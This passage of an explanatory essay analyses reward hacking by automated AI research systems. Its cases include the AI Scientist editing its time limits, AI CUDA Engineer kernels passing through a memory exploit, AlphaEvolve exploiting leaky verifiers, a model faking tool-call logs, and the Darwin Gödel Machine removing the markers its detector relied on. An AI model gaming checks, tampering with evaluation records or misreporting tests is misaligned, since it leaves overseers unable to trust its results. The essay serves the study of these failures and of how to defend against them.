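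| How the relaunch ended | someone intervened | not stated | the script crashed |
| Time limit | no figure | two hours, in a screenshot | two hours, raised to four in one edit |
| Isolation | "minimal direct sandboxing" | sandboxing recommended as a remedy | "controlled sandbox" |

The 2024 description of the sandboxing is more convincing than the 2026 account, even though the later account quotes the AI Scientist team and two of its members helped write it. The team wrote the 2024 description closer to the events, and it fits better with what happened. A sandbox with a cap on processes would have contained the relaunch without anyone's help, and a storage quota would probably have stopped the checkpoints well before they reached a terabyte. "Controlled sandbox" may just mean that the experiments ran in their own folder on a research machine.

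The 2024 paper does not describe the AI Scientist escaping from a secure environment, and the system ran with little containment. A reader could conclude otherwise from Dharna and colleagues, who present the case under the title "The AI Scientist Breaks Out of Constraints" and write that the system sometimes targeted its "evaluation sandbox".

The two-hour figure is better supported. A time-out message in one of Sakana AI's 2024 screenshots shows a limit of 7,200 seconds. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, also gives this limit for each experiment.

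In a statement for the 2026 account, the AI Scientist team described the attempts as easy to spot and patch at current levels of capability. They worried more about what a more devious agent might try and how people would oversee it. This matches the argument in *AI Finds A Way* that language models have brought old forms of reward hacking into new settings.

### Missing guardrails and the authors' advice

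Lu and colleagues also reported some benefits from the lack of guardrails. They had forgotten to create the results folder in the grokking template, and the system fixed the resulting error in every run that produced a paper. It also produced plots they had not expected, such as one in the diffusion paper showing how the weight on each of two parts of the network changed during image generation.

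These benefits came from the freedom to edit the experiment, which a sandbox need not remove. A model can still create a missing folder or draw a new plot inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and limits. It is harder for designers to make the model treat a time limit differently from a missing folder. In both cases an experiment failed, Aider received the error, and the model changed the code to remove the obstacle. The missing folder was a mistake and the time limit was deliberate, but an error message might not show the difference. Designers could state which limits are fixed, or keep them out of the files the model edits.

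Lu and colleagues recommended strict sandboxing for anyone running the system, with containers, storage limits, and no internet access except to Semantic Scholar. A storage limit would have restricted the space the checkpoints used. A container could have controlled the relaunch if it also capped the number of processes. Restricting internet access would have prevented the model from downloading new libraries, but not from importing ones already on the machine.

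None of these measures would necessarily have protected a time limit inside the experiment file. That requires a timer in the runner, where the released code has it. If the commenter's guess about the earlier code is correct, the team moved the limit out of the model's reach before releasing the code, the same kind of repair that Lenat made to Eurisko. The 2024 paper does not mention such a change.

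Lu and colleagues also stored copies of all the files they executed so that the results would be reproducible. Someone could use these copies to search every version of an experiment for changes to its limits. Counting those changes would have provided the missing rates.

### The second version and the journal paper

The second version of the AI Scientist, from 2025, doesn't need a template. According to Lu and colleagues' journal paper, a language model writes the experiment from scratch and the system explores variations in a tree, where each node is one version of the code and its results. Each node's code can run for at most an hour. If it fails, the system marks the node as buggy and may try to repair it later. A language model compares the working nodes on performance, the course of training and the quality of the plots, and chooses which to develop further. The search has four stages,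 and the best node from each becomes the starting point for the next.

This gives scores more influence than they had in the reported runs of the first version. An experiment that leaked later characters into its predictions could look like the best node, and all the work in the next stage would build on it. Attractive plots can also help a node get chosen. An online lesson about the system, *AI Scientist v2*, warns that the automatic critique of figures produced polished graphics that concealed weak experiments.

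The journal paper's main text and methods do not discuss the relaunch, the time-limit edits or sandboxing. They state that a Python interpreter runs the generated code, and they call for more research on keeping open-ended AI safe. A short account of the 2024 behaviours would have been useful, particularly because the second version needs more internet access. That version can write code to download datasets from Hugging Face, an online repository of models and data, so a user who followed the 2024 advice to block everything except Semantic Scholar would have to allow Hugging Face too or supply the data locally.

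*AI Scientist v2* reports that the public code for the second version carries a warning that the developers cannot guarantee safety. The software runs code from a language model and could use dangerous packages, access the web without control or start unintended processes. The risks from packages and processes correspond to the unfamiliar libraries and the relaunch of 2024. The warning leaves users to set up their own protection.

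The journal paper also reports how human reviewers assessed the system's work. The team submitted three papers from the second version to a conference workshop, whose reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One paper scored 6.33, above the average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it. The team withdrew it, as planned. This was a better test than an automated score because the system had no access to the reviewers' judgments while it was working. However, the test was small and fairly lenient. People had picked the most promising outputs at each stage, the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

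The automated reviewer remained a weak check. On papers from 2025, which the underlying model could not have seen in training, it accepted 52% of those the conference had rejected. The first version's reviewer had accepted 31% of the rejected papers in its own test set. Lu and colleagues used the new reviewer to show that papers improved with newer language models. The trend may well be real, but some of the apparent improvement could come from papers that appeal to a generous reviewer.

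A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), describes dozens of later systems that apply the AI Scientist's approach to particular fields. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) still uses the second version as a comparison for its own system, Station. To make the comparison fair, the researchers added nodes to the AI Scientist's search until its experiments had run for at least as long in total as Station's. Some newer agents work in containers, including Faraday, the research agent in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), which is also instructed to monitor its time budget.

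## The AI CUDA Engineer and AlphaEvolve: programs that satisfied the checker

The AI Scientist's reviewer was unreliable, but in the reported runs its scores did not influence later ideas. Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, published six months later, used its evaluator to choose between candidates throughout the search. That evaluator had a flaw, and some of the system's best scores came from programs that passed because of it.

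### Kernels and their scores

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that performs thousands of simple calculations at once, and a kernel is a program that runs on it. Each thread of a kernel usually computes a small part of the output, such as one entry of a matrix. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing kernels. Most machine-learning researchers never write kernels themselves, because PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, provides them for common operations.

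A custom kernel can still be faster. If a network adds two arrays and then sets the negative values to zero, PyTorch normally runs one kernel for the addition, writes the result to memory, and runs a second kernel that reads it back. A "fused" kernel does both steps in one pass, so it skips that write and read.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presented a system meant to find such kernels automatically. Language models first translated PyTorch code into a working CUDA kernel. An evolutionary search then prompted them to combine and improve earlier kernels, and an archive kept useful ones as starting points for later tasks. Clark (2025) wrote in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 401* that the models came from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the reasoning models among them could solve the hardest tasks.

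The tasks came from KernelBench, a public benchmark. *CudaForge* (2025), which describes a later system tested on the same benchmark, gives its contents as 100 single operations, 100 short combinations of operations and 50 complete networks. Each task comes with a reference version in PyTorch. A kernel k has to compile and produce the same output as the reference, and its score is then

p(k) = (time taken by PyTorch) / (time taken by k)

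A speed-up is not valid if the kernel's output is wrong. The true value u(k) of a kernel k is the time it would save in real use, where it must give correct results for any data a network supplies.

### How a kernel can pass with an old answer

Sakana AI later described the flaw as a memory exploit in the evaluation code. According to outside accounts, the kernels reused memory that still held earlier results. The following example uses invented numbers and a simplified order of events to show how this can work.

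Suppose the task is to double every number in a list. The input is 1, 2, 3, 4, so the correct output is 2, 4, 6, 8.

| Step | What happens | Contents of memory block X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PyTorch computes the reference answer and stores it in block X | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| 2 | The evaluator copies the answer elsewhere and releases block X | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| 3 | The candidate kernel's code requests space for its output and receives block X | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
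| 4 | The kernel finishes without writing anything | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| 5 | The evaluator compares block X with its copy and finds a match | 2, 4, 6, 8 |

Steps 2 and 3 are normal behaviour. Releasing memory does not erase it, because erasing takes time, and PyTorch keeps released blocks to reuse them quickly for requests of a similar size. CUDA code written for PyTorch often reserves its output with `torch::empty`, which does not clear the memory either. A correct kernel overwrites every element, so the old data does no harm. The evaluator, however, wrongly treats whatever is in the output block as the candidate's result.

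A search could reach this exploit in small steps, starting with an ordinary programming error. Suppose PyTorch takes 100 microseconds on a realistic list, and a kernel takes 5 microseconds to start plus 95 to do all the work. A kernel with an indexing bug that skips half the list takes 52.5 microseconds, a speedup of 1.9. One that skips three quarters scores about 3.5, and one that does nothing scores 20. All of them pass, so selection favours whichever does the least work.

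Testing on new inputs would not necessarily help. If the next list is 5, 1, 7, 3, the reference run leaves 10, 2, 14, 6 in block X, and the kernel passes again. As with the Self-Taught Optimizer, a held-out test has the same fault as the evaluator. Averaging more timings doesn't help either, because the error is not noise. Sakana AI averaged its timings over 2,000 runs, according to *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026).

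The fix in this example is simple. The evaluator can fill block X with meaningless values before the candidate runs, or run the candidate before the reference. It can also reject impossibly short run times, since the speed of the chip's memory sets a minimum time for writing a large output.

Leftover data can hide ordinary bugs as well. Wafer, a start-up that evaluates kernels written by language models, describes one that requested more on-chip memory than was available and failed silently. The kernel then read whatever data was at the address, and that data changed between runs. Wafer now runs a kernel repeatedly, requires the outputs to match bit for bit, and clears PyTorch's cached memory between timings.

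### The claim and the correction

Sakana AI published its paper on 20 February 2025 and claimed speed-ups of up to 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. Outside users tested the kernels within days. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model* reports that one user found a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the original code was subtly wrong.

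Sakana AI posted a correction, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces under the date 22 February. The company credited a user called main_horse with finding the problem and acknowledged that evolutionary search with language models "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox". The memory exploit had let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, as *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) also records. Sakana AI said it had found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

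Outsiders could find the flaw quickly because Sakana AI had released the kernels, and anyone who ran them could measure a slowdown instead of the claimed gain. The company deserves some credit for the release and for a prompt correction, but a 100-fold speed-up over a mature library should have led it to test the kernels outside the benchmark first.

The released archive of about 30,000 kernels remained in use after the correction. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* compares its own kernels with the archive's on 59 problems. For each problem, the comparison uses the fastest archive kernel that was marked correct and also passed a review, which rejected kernels that exploited the benchmark or merely called PyTorch. Anyone who reuses the archive without such a filter risks comparing their work with false scores.

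### A stricter benchmark

The revised work appeared in September. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, reran KernelBench's first 200 tasks with a new version of the system and then screened the tasks themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already identified about 40 problematic tasks in the whole benchmark. Lange and colleagues adapted its criteria and excluded a task if:

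- its outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, so that rounding errors could hide a wrong answer;
- its outputs hardly varied between random seeds, or were nearly uniform along one dimension;
- changing the input hardly changed the output;
- the PyTorch reference did unnecessary work, as judged by the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Nearly 90 of the 200 tasks were listed as compromised, most of them only because the reference implementation was inefficient. Excluding these tasks reduced the average speed-up from 3.13x to 1.49x.

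The second figure is much more believable, but it does not correct the February claim, which was about the best kernels. These figures are averages, and the new system used newer models. Averages of ratios are also sensitive to a few extreme values. The two examples that Lange and colleagues print, kernels with speed-ups of 51 and 124, would alone add almost 0.9 to an average over 200 tasks.

The kernel with the 51-fold speed-up multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero except along its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The PyTorch reference treats this as a full matrix multiplication. If the diagonal matrix has n rows, each entry of the result takes n multiplications, and all but one of them involve a zero. The kernel skips those and does one multiplication per entry. A single line of better PyTorch is also faster than the reference, so the speed-up is weak evidence of skill at writing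 kernels.

KernelBench tests each task on only one input configuration, and the same kernel shows why fixed input sizes are risky. As printed, it handles columns in blocks of 128, and threads that run past the end of a row write a zero to the next memory location they compute. No thread runs past the end when the number of columns is a multiple of 128, but with other widths the zeros could overwrite correct results in the following row.

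The kernel with the 124-fold speed-up is correct for any ordinary input, and the fault is entirely in the task. The task applies a transposed convolution, which is slow to compute, averages the result down to one channel, and then applies softmax, which turns a set of numbers into shares that sum to 1. With a single number x, softmax gives e^x / e^x, which is always 1. Every element of the output is therefore the same constant for any input, and the kernel just writes that constant. Its code still contains the loops for the convolution, but nothing uses their result, so a compiler can remove them.

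Unlike the kernels that used the memory exploit, these two would not fail outside the evaluator. A stricter correctness check would reject a kernel that returns an old answer, but it would have to accept one that returns the constant, because the constant is correct. To rule out such kernels, the designers have to change the task.

Lange and colleagues' new benchmark, robust-kbench, addresses both kinds of problem. It tests kernels from several starting states and on several input configurations, times them in more than one way, and uses profiling tools to examine what they do on the chip. Its tasks come from realistic networks, including an image classifier and parts of a Llama language model. It tests both the forward pass, which produces a network's output, and the backward pass, which training requires.

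On twelve of these tasks, the system sped up the forward pass by up to 2.5 times and the backward pass by less. Some of those gains depended on the input size used in the search. When the researchers changed the size, kernels for two simple operations lost performance, while the kernel for a block of an image network kept its advantage. A correct kernel that is fast at only one size is a less serious problem than one that skips the work, but users with other input sizes still wouldn't get the reported speed-up.

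The new system also used language models to screen kernels before running them. One checked whether a kernel would compile (right about 82% of the time), another checked its memory access (about 80%) and a third checked its numerical accuracy (about 73%). Each round produced eight candidates, and the system ran only the four best-rated ones on a GPU. Screening raised the share of valid forward-pass kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%. The accuracy figures are for ordinary errors, so they don't show how well the models would recognise a kernel that exploits the evaluator. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* later measured exploitation in kernel optimisation directly.

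### AlphaEvolve and loose verifiers

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve faces a similar problem in mathematics, where checking an answer is usually easier. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao et al. (2025) used it on 67 problems. Most of these involve finding an object, such as an arrangement of points or a set of integers, that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. By late May 2025, AlphaEvolve had slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of the problems, matched it on 36 and fallen short on the rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

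In the mode they used most, AlphaEvolve evolves search programs instead of the objects themselves. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. A verifier written by the researchers computes that score. (In this work "verifier" means the evaluator.)

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the set-up instead of finding real solutions. They describe some verifiers as leaky, for instance because they tested a condition at a limited number of points when it should hold everywhere. Tao calls the system "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the verification code, in a blog post copied on neonvagabond.xyz as *math discovery at scale*.

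In their first problem, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the verifier estimated certain integrals numerically. Numerical integration evaluates a function at selected points and fills in the rest, so a function that varies wildly between those points can make the estimate badly wrong. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually proposed highly irregular functions with impossibly high scores. The researchers write that they would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed size, which a computer can integrate exactly.

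Another problem is whether a convex polygon exists in which every vertex has at least four other vertices at the same distance from it. The first verifier accepted distances that were only approximately equal. If four vertices lie within a billionth of a unit of each other, their distances from a fifth vertex differ by at most a billionth, so a verifier with a looser tolerance would accept them as equal. Georgiev and colleagues therefore scaled the polygon to a fixed size and divided its error by the square of its shortest side, which heavily penalizes vertices that are close together. With this change, AlphaEvolve did not find a polygon that solved the problem.

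### A worked case: too few triangles

The clearest case concerns graphs, which are sets of points, some of them joined by edges. The edge density ρ of a graph is the share of possible edges that it contains, and its triangle density is the share of its triples of points that form triangles. The problem is to find the lowest possible triangle density for each ρ in very large graphs. Alexander Razborov had already solved it. The minimum is zero up to ρ = 1/2 and then rises in a series of arcs, each bulging upwards between its ends.

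Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for 100 graphs, encoded as lists of numbers, without saying what the lists were for. The verifier plotted each graph as a point, with edge density on the horizontal axis and triangle density on the vertical, and joined neighbouring points with straight lines. The score was the area under these lines, which AlphaEvolve had to minimise. The researchers soon obtained an area smaller than the one under Razborov's curve, a score no real solution could achieve.

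The straight lines caused the error. The first arc runs from (1/2, 0) to (2/3, 2/9), and graphs exist at both ends. Halfway between them, at ρ = 7/12, the straight line has a height of 1/9, or about 0.111. Razborov's formula gives a minimum of about 0.119 there, so the line passes through a combination that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve had chosen its points so that the lines cut off as much of the arcs as possible. Adding a graph at ρ = 7/12, even the best possible one, would have made the score worse.

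The repair used two facts about the true minimum, C(ρ). It never falls as ρ increases, and it never rises more than three times as fast as ρ. For any ρ′ larger than ρ,

C(ρ) ≤ C(ρ′) ≤ C(ρ) + 3(ρ′ − ρ)

From each point, the new verifier drew a horizontal line to the left and a line with slope 3 to the right, and measured the area below all the lines. This area always includes everything under the true curve. Gaps between points now worsen the score, because the verifier fills them with the worst case that the known points allow.

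The difference shows up even with two or three graphs. The true area under the first arc is about 0.0194, and the two rules give these areas over the same stretch:

| Rule | Graphs at the two ends only | With the best graph at ρ = 7/12 added |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.0185 | 0.0192 |
| Horizontal and slope-3 lines | 0.0288 | 0.0243 |

Under the first rule, both areas are impossibly small and the extra graph makes the score worse. Under the second, both are too large and the extra graph improves the score. With the new verifier, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

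AlphaEvolve found this exploit without being told that the problem was about graphs. The researchers noticed it because they already knew the answer.

### Exact checking and what it costs

In the published accounts, the AI CUDA Engineer and AlphaEvolve both left their evaluators unchanged, and candidates passed because the evaluators accepted some they should have rejected. These are odd solutions rather than tampering, so comparing an evaluator's files before and after a run would show no changes. Lenat's repair to Eurisko, which put some code out of the program's reach, would not have helped here.

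Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the choice of verifier strongly affects the results, and they call for carefully designed, robust evaluation. In several problems they replaced approximate calculation with exact calculation. Computers usually use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a fixed number of digits, while rational arithmetic keeps exact fractions. For a problem about where a function last changes sign, they tried both a fast floating-point verifier that could accept invalid solutions and a slower, more reliable one that used fractions. A related problem, on how densely spheres can fill space, required extended precision and fractions.

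Exact checking can also restrict the search. To count how many points lie on a set of lines, a verifier has to check whether each point is exactly on a line, and rounding makes this unreliable. The researchers therefore allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This solved the rounding problem but excluded valid arrangements that cannot exist on such a grid.

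Strict scores can also give a search little guidance. In a problem about infinitely long cylinders that must all touch each other, the verifier could have counted the touching cylinders and rejected any illegal arrangement, but almost every small change would then have left the score the same. The researchers instead based the score on the distances between the cylinders, which made the search faster by letting AlphaEvolve improve an arrangement gradually. This score allowed an exploit with nearly parallel cylinders, where small numerical errors matter, so the researchers required all contacts to fall inside a cube of side 100.

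A sensible compromise is to search with an approximate score and check the winner more strictly. In a problem about polynomials, the verifier tested each candidate at relatively few points during the search, and the researchers checked the results at more points afterwards. For the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions with a tiny remaining error, and a mathematical argument then showed that an exact arrangement existed nearby. In one case, another system, AlphaProof, turned a proof about AlphaEvolve's construction into a form that a computer could check line by line.

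A rigorous check may give a less impressive number. For a three-dimensional version of the problem of moving a sofa round a corner, the researchers estimated the volume of AlphaEvolve's best shape at 1.84 but could guarantee only that it was at least 1.81. Even the lower figure was higher than their estimates for the two earlier designs, 1.74 and 1.77.

GPU kernels are harder to check this way. Anyone can test a finished list of sphere positions with separate software, but a kernel has to work on inputs that nobody has tried, and its speed depends on the chip, software version and data size. An evaluator can compare outputs more carefully, but no finite set of test runs guarantees that a kernel will be correct and fast in general.

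Exact scores can still mislead when the test cases are narrower than the goal. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the researchers asked for a program that worked on grids of every size but tested it only on sizes that were perfect squares. The program found the best tiling for those sizes but was inconsistent on others, like the kernels that were fast at only one input size. In a problem about sums and products, AlphaEvolve did slightly better than the expected growth rate for primes of around a billion. The researchers concluded that this happened because the primes were still relatively small, and that the advantage would disappear for much larger ones.

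A surprisingly good score is not always an exploit. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, the researchers believed they knew exactly which pairs of constants made a certain inequality true, and they used AlphaEvolve to confirm this by ruling out all the others. It could not rule out some pairs just outside the region they expected. When they examined its polynomials, they realised they had overlooked the condition that the roots must sum to zero. They proposed two stronger inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

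## The Darwin Gödel Machine: removing the markers that detected false tool use

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent edits its own code to produce better versions of itself, whereas the AI CUDA Engineer and AlphaEvolve search for programs that play no part in the search. Some of the agent's code writes the records used to evaluate it. In one experiment, the designers wanted to stop the agent from claiming to have run tests it had never run. One version earned a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect such claims.

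### From proofs to tests

The system takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that nobody has fully built. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with axioms about its hardware, its initial code, its environment and its goal. The goal is a utility function, typically the expected total of future rewards:

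u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward at time t, and T is the end of the machine's life. One part of the program works on the task. Another part, the proof searcher, generates possible rewrites and tries to prove this about one of them:

u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep running the current code)

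The current code would keep searching for rewrites, so the right-hand side already includes any it might find later. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting. The proof also has to cover everything the rewritten program would do, including further rewrites. Schmidhuber calls such changes globally optimal, though only relative to the axioms and the utility function.

A Gödel machine has to reject any change it can't prove is an improvement. That would rule out nearly every change to an agent built on a language model, because nobody can derive from axioms how the model will respond to a new tool or prompt. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes, so they used coding benchmarks instead. Schmidhuber's earlier "success-story algorithm" also relied on measurement, checking whether reward came in faster after each self-modification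 and undoing those that hadn't helped. He regarded this as much weaker in theory than proof, and saw similar drawbacks in Lenat's self-modifying program.

Requiring proofs would stop a lucky test result from passing as an improvement, but the machine could still exploit its objective, because the utility function u measures the reward it receives, whatever its designers wanted. If the reward came from a faulty detector, the machine could validly prove that disabling the detector raises the reward. A Gödel machine may replace its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one, and this rule protects a badly chosen goal as much as a good one. In Schmidhuber's example, a machine rewarded for repeating one pleasure-centre-activating action as fast as possible might delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher.

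### The search and its results

Each iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine started with two parents on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot. OpenAI's o1 model wrote a feature request for each parent, which the parent then implemented in its own code. On SWE-bench, a child went on to the last 140 tasks only if it had solved more than 40% of the first 60 and ranked among the top two agents in the archive.

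The code that Zhang and colleagues released is consistent with their statement that this outer search was fixed. One file runs the search, another contains the initial agent, and the evaluation code for each benchmark has its own folder. But this layout doesn't show which files an agent could write to during a run, so we can't tell from it whether agents could also modify the evaluation code.

The gains, 30 percentage points on SWE-bench and 16.5 on Polyglot, came from better tools and workflows. The best agents could view part of a file, replace a single passage without overwriting the rest, and make several attempts at a task before choosing one. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5%. The strongest independently checked open-source agent at the time solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks.

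The archive seems to have helped. A version of the system that kept only its latest working agent reached 23.0% on SWE-bench, and one that always chose the highest scorer as the parent reached 39.7%. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

### Fake tool calls

On SWE-bench, the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To use a tool, the model sends a structured request to the agent's program, which runs the tool and returns the output. Zhang and colleagues found that when the context became very long, with all the earlier tool calls in it, Claude tended to write both the request and the output itself as ordinary text, so no tool ran.

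The example task involved Django, a Python framework for building websites. Claude wrote out a test command and then a log in which six tests passed in 0.001 seconds. It explained what each test had checked, said the tests were suspiciously fast because they only simulated the database program, and concluded that the problem was fixed.

A fake log can cause further errors because it becomes part of the agent's context. Sakana AI's blog post *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that the agent later mistakenly treated its proposed changes as if they had passed all the tests.

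### A score for hallucination

The researchers then tried to use the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this fault, which they call tool-use hallucination. They kept the settings of the main SWE-bench experiment, but gave the system a new score and tested each agent on only three tasks. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for a log with no fake tool use. If it had none, it could earn up to one more point for using tools in every call to Claude. Treating both points as all or nothing, the proxy score is

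p = (1/3) × [h₁(1 + t₁) + h₂(1 + t₂) + h₃(1 + t₃)]

where hᵢ is 1 if the log of task i shows no fake tool use, tᵢ is 1 if every call on that task used a tool, and both are otherwise 0. The highest possible score is 2. The second point presumably keeps an agent from doing well merely by avoiding tools.

To detect fake tool use, the researchers had the agent's program add markers to its record whenever a tool ran. A checking function then searched for those markers in Claude's own text. Only the program was supposed to write them, so a marker in Claude's text meant that Claude had imitated the record of a real call. This check works only if Claude copies the markers along with the rest of the format, so it would miss a fake call written in another format.

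The markers were in the agent's own code, which it could edit. The researchers told it not to change them and hid the checking functions from it while it modified itself.

The researchers considered three tasks enough because an agent that invents tool use on one task is likely to do so on others. Three tasks will usually catch an agent that does this often, but not one that does it occasionally. An agent that invents tool use on 30% of tasks would pass all three about a third of the time if the tasks were independent (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), and more often if its failures clustered. Over 150 iterations, many agents had a chance to pass by luck. Some of Charles Ofria's digital organisms had passed a single test in the same way, because they performed a forbidden task only some of the time.

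### Node 96: a partial solution

The agent labelled node 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest score in the run, and Zhang and colleagues found no objective hacking in it. Over three tasks, 1.67 is a total of five points. Under the formula above, an agent can get five points only by earning two points on two of the tasks and one on the third, where at least one call to Claude used no tool. An agent that the detector caught on even one task could earn at most four points, for a score of 1.33. The detector therefore probably found no fake tool use by node 96, and the agent lost a point because it didn't use a tool in every call.

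The versions leading to node 96 first improved the logging of tool calls, which made it easier to tell real calls from invented ones. Later versions tried various remedies, including deleting a fake tool call from the output text when the program determined that the tool had not run.

That remedy is close to an exploit, because the model still invents the call and the program removes the evidence. It is a real improvement if the program deletes the fake log before the model's next turn, since the model then can't mistake it for a real test result. If the program deletes the log only from the record that the detector reads, the score rises but the agent is still misled. The researchers judged node 96 to be a partial but real solution, which suggests the first case. They do not report testing it on further tasks, so it is unclear how well it would have worked elsewhere.

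### Node 114: a perfect score

Node 114 scored 2.0 after only two modifications to the original agent. The second changed the code that recorded tool calls. The old code stored the tool's name, input and result under three special markers, and the model's next response under a fourth. The new code stored the same information under ordinary labels such as "tool_invocation". A comment in the code described this as a structured format used "instead of text markers".

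The table shows why the detector then found nothing.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Record of a real tool call | name, input and result under special markers | name, input and result under ordinary labels |
| Fake call that copies this format | contains a special marker | contains only ordinary labels |
| Outcome of the check | fake tool use detected | nothing detected |

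The checking function still worked as written, searching Claude's text for the markers. But the program no longer produced them, so Claude no longer had examples to copy. The agent could keep inventing tool calls without losing points, and Zhang and colleagues report that it had not solved the underlying problem.

This accounts for the first point on each task, but the second is harder to explain. If the check for tool use also depended on the markers, node 114 should have lost that point when they were removed. It received a full score, so the check must have either detected real tool calls in some other way or given credit when it found nothing wrong. GenProg's empty list had passed its sorting test for the second reason. The paper does not print the hidden functions, so it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

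Node 114 tampered with the records that the evaluator used, but not with the evaluator itself. It resembles the evolved program that deleted the files of correct answers, except that node 114 deleted no information. A person reading its log could still see which tools had run, and a detector updated to look for the new labels might have worked again.

The exploit probably did not spread to later agents. In the main experiments, agents with a perfect score could not become parents, and the researchers say they kept the other settings the same here. The rule presumably exists because such agents cannot improve further on their benchmark, but it would also have prevented node 114 from producing descendants.

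A less successful exploit would not have faced this barrier. The paper does not explain how the researchers fitted a score of up to 2 into the formula for choosing parents. If they halved the score, an exploit that scored 1.67 would have had a selection weight of about 0.97 before it had any children, close to the maximum of 1. The exploit would also have attracted less attention than one with a perfect score.

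### Two separate faults

Sakana AI describes both the fake logs and the removal of the markers as cases in which the system "hacked its reward function", but only the removal fits that description.

Fake tool calls did not raise the proxy score in either the main experiments or the hallucination experiment. In the main experiments, the score came from SWE-bench's private tests, run on the agent's patch. An invented log could not make a broken patch pass those tests. It was more likely to lower the score, because an agent may stop before fixing the bug if the log shows its tests passing. In the hallucination experiment, an agent lost points whenever the detector flagged a fake tool call.

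The fake logs were a fault of the underlying model in long contexts. The search did not have to discover them, and selection did not favour them. Removing the markers raised the detector's score without making the agent's reports of its tool use any more accurate. Counting both as reward hacking makes the hacking look more varied than it was and hides their need for different remedies. A better model or a shorter context might reduce the fake logs, but neither would protect the markers from an agent that can edit the code that writes them.

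The two accounts also leave some doubt about how often the system removed the markers. Sakana AI writes that this happened "in some cases", but the paper describes only node 114 in detail. The researchers mention other objective hacking that occurred when the checking functions were visible, but they don't say what form it took.

### Gaming or a careless rewrite

The Decoder article *Sakana AI's Darwin-Gödel Machine evolves by rewriting its own code* reported that the system "deliberately" removed the markers. The published evidence does not establish that the removal was deliberate.

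The best evidence for deliberate gaming is that the agent had been told to leave the markers alone. The comment in the new code also shows that the model knew it was replacing them, and the edit replaced all four, so it was not a slip in a single line. The checking functions were hidden, but the markers were visible in the agent's code, and the instruction to preserve them implied that something depended on them. A capable model could have guessed from this what the functions looked for.

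However, the model could not read the checking functions, so it had no direct way to predict that the change would produce a perfect score. Its stated reason is also plausible. Programmers often replace text markers with structured records, and better records of tool use were a sensible first step towards fixing the hallucination. The agents that led to node 96 also started with improved logging. The change preserved the name, input and result of every call, which was unnecessary for defeating the detector.

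A careless rewrite seems at least as likely as a deliberate one. Language models do drop instructions when they revise code. The Self-Taught Optimizer, for example, removed written limits, with a comment giving simplicity as the reason. But such a comment is weak evidence of why a model made a change, since the model wrote it too. The feature request that led to the removal of the markers would be better evidence. A request only for cleaner logs would favour carelessness, while a request to avoid detection would favour gaming. Zhang and colleagues have released the model outputs from the paper's experiments, so others can look for the request, and a later audit examined the released runs for tampering more generally.

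The search responds only to the score, so whether the model removed the markers deliberately matters mainly for choosing a remedy. A clearer instruction might prevent a careless rewrite, but a model that was trying to raise its score might ignore any instruction if breaking it would help.

### The authors' lessons

The researchers' most specific advice is to hide the checks. They report that objective hacking occurred "more frequently" when the agent could see the checking functions. This is plausible, because a model that can read a check can look for its flaws directly. But they do not give rates or say how many runs they compared or how they identified the hacking. With only a few runs, the difference could be due to chance. Hiding the functions is also not enough, since node 114 defeated a check it could not read.

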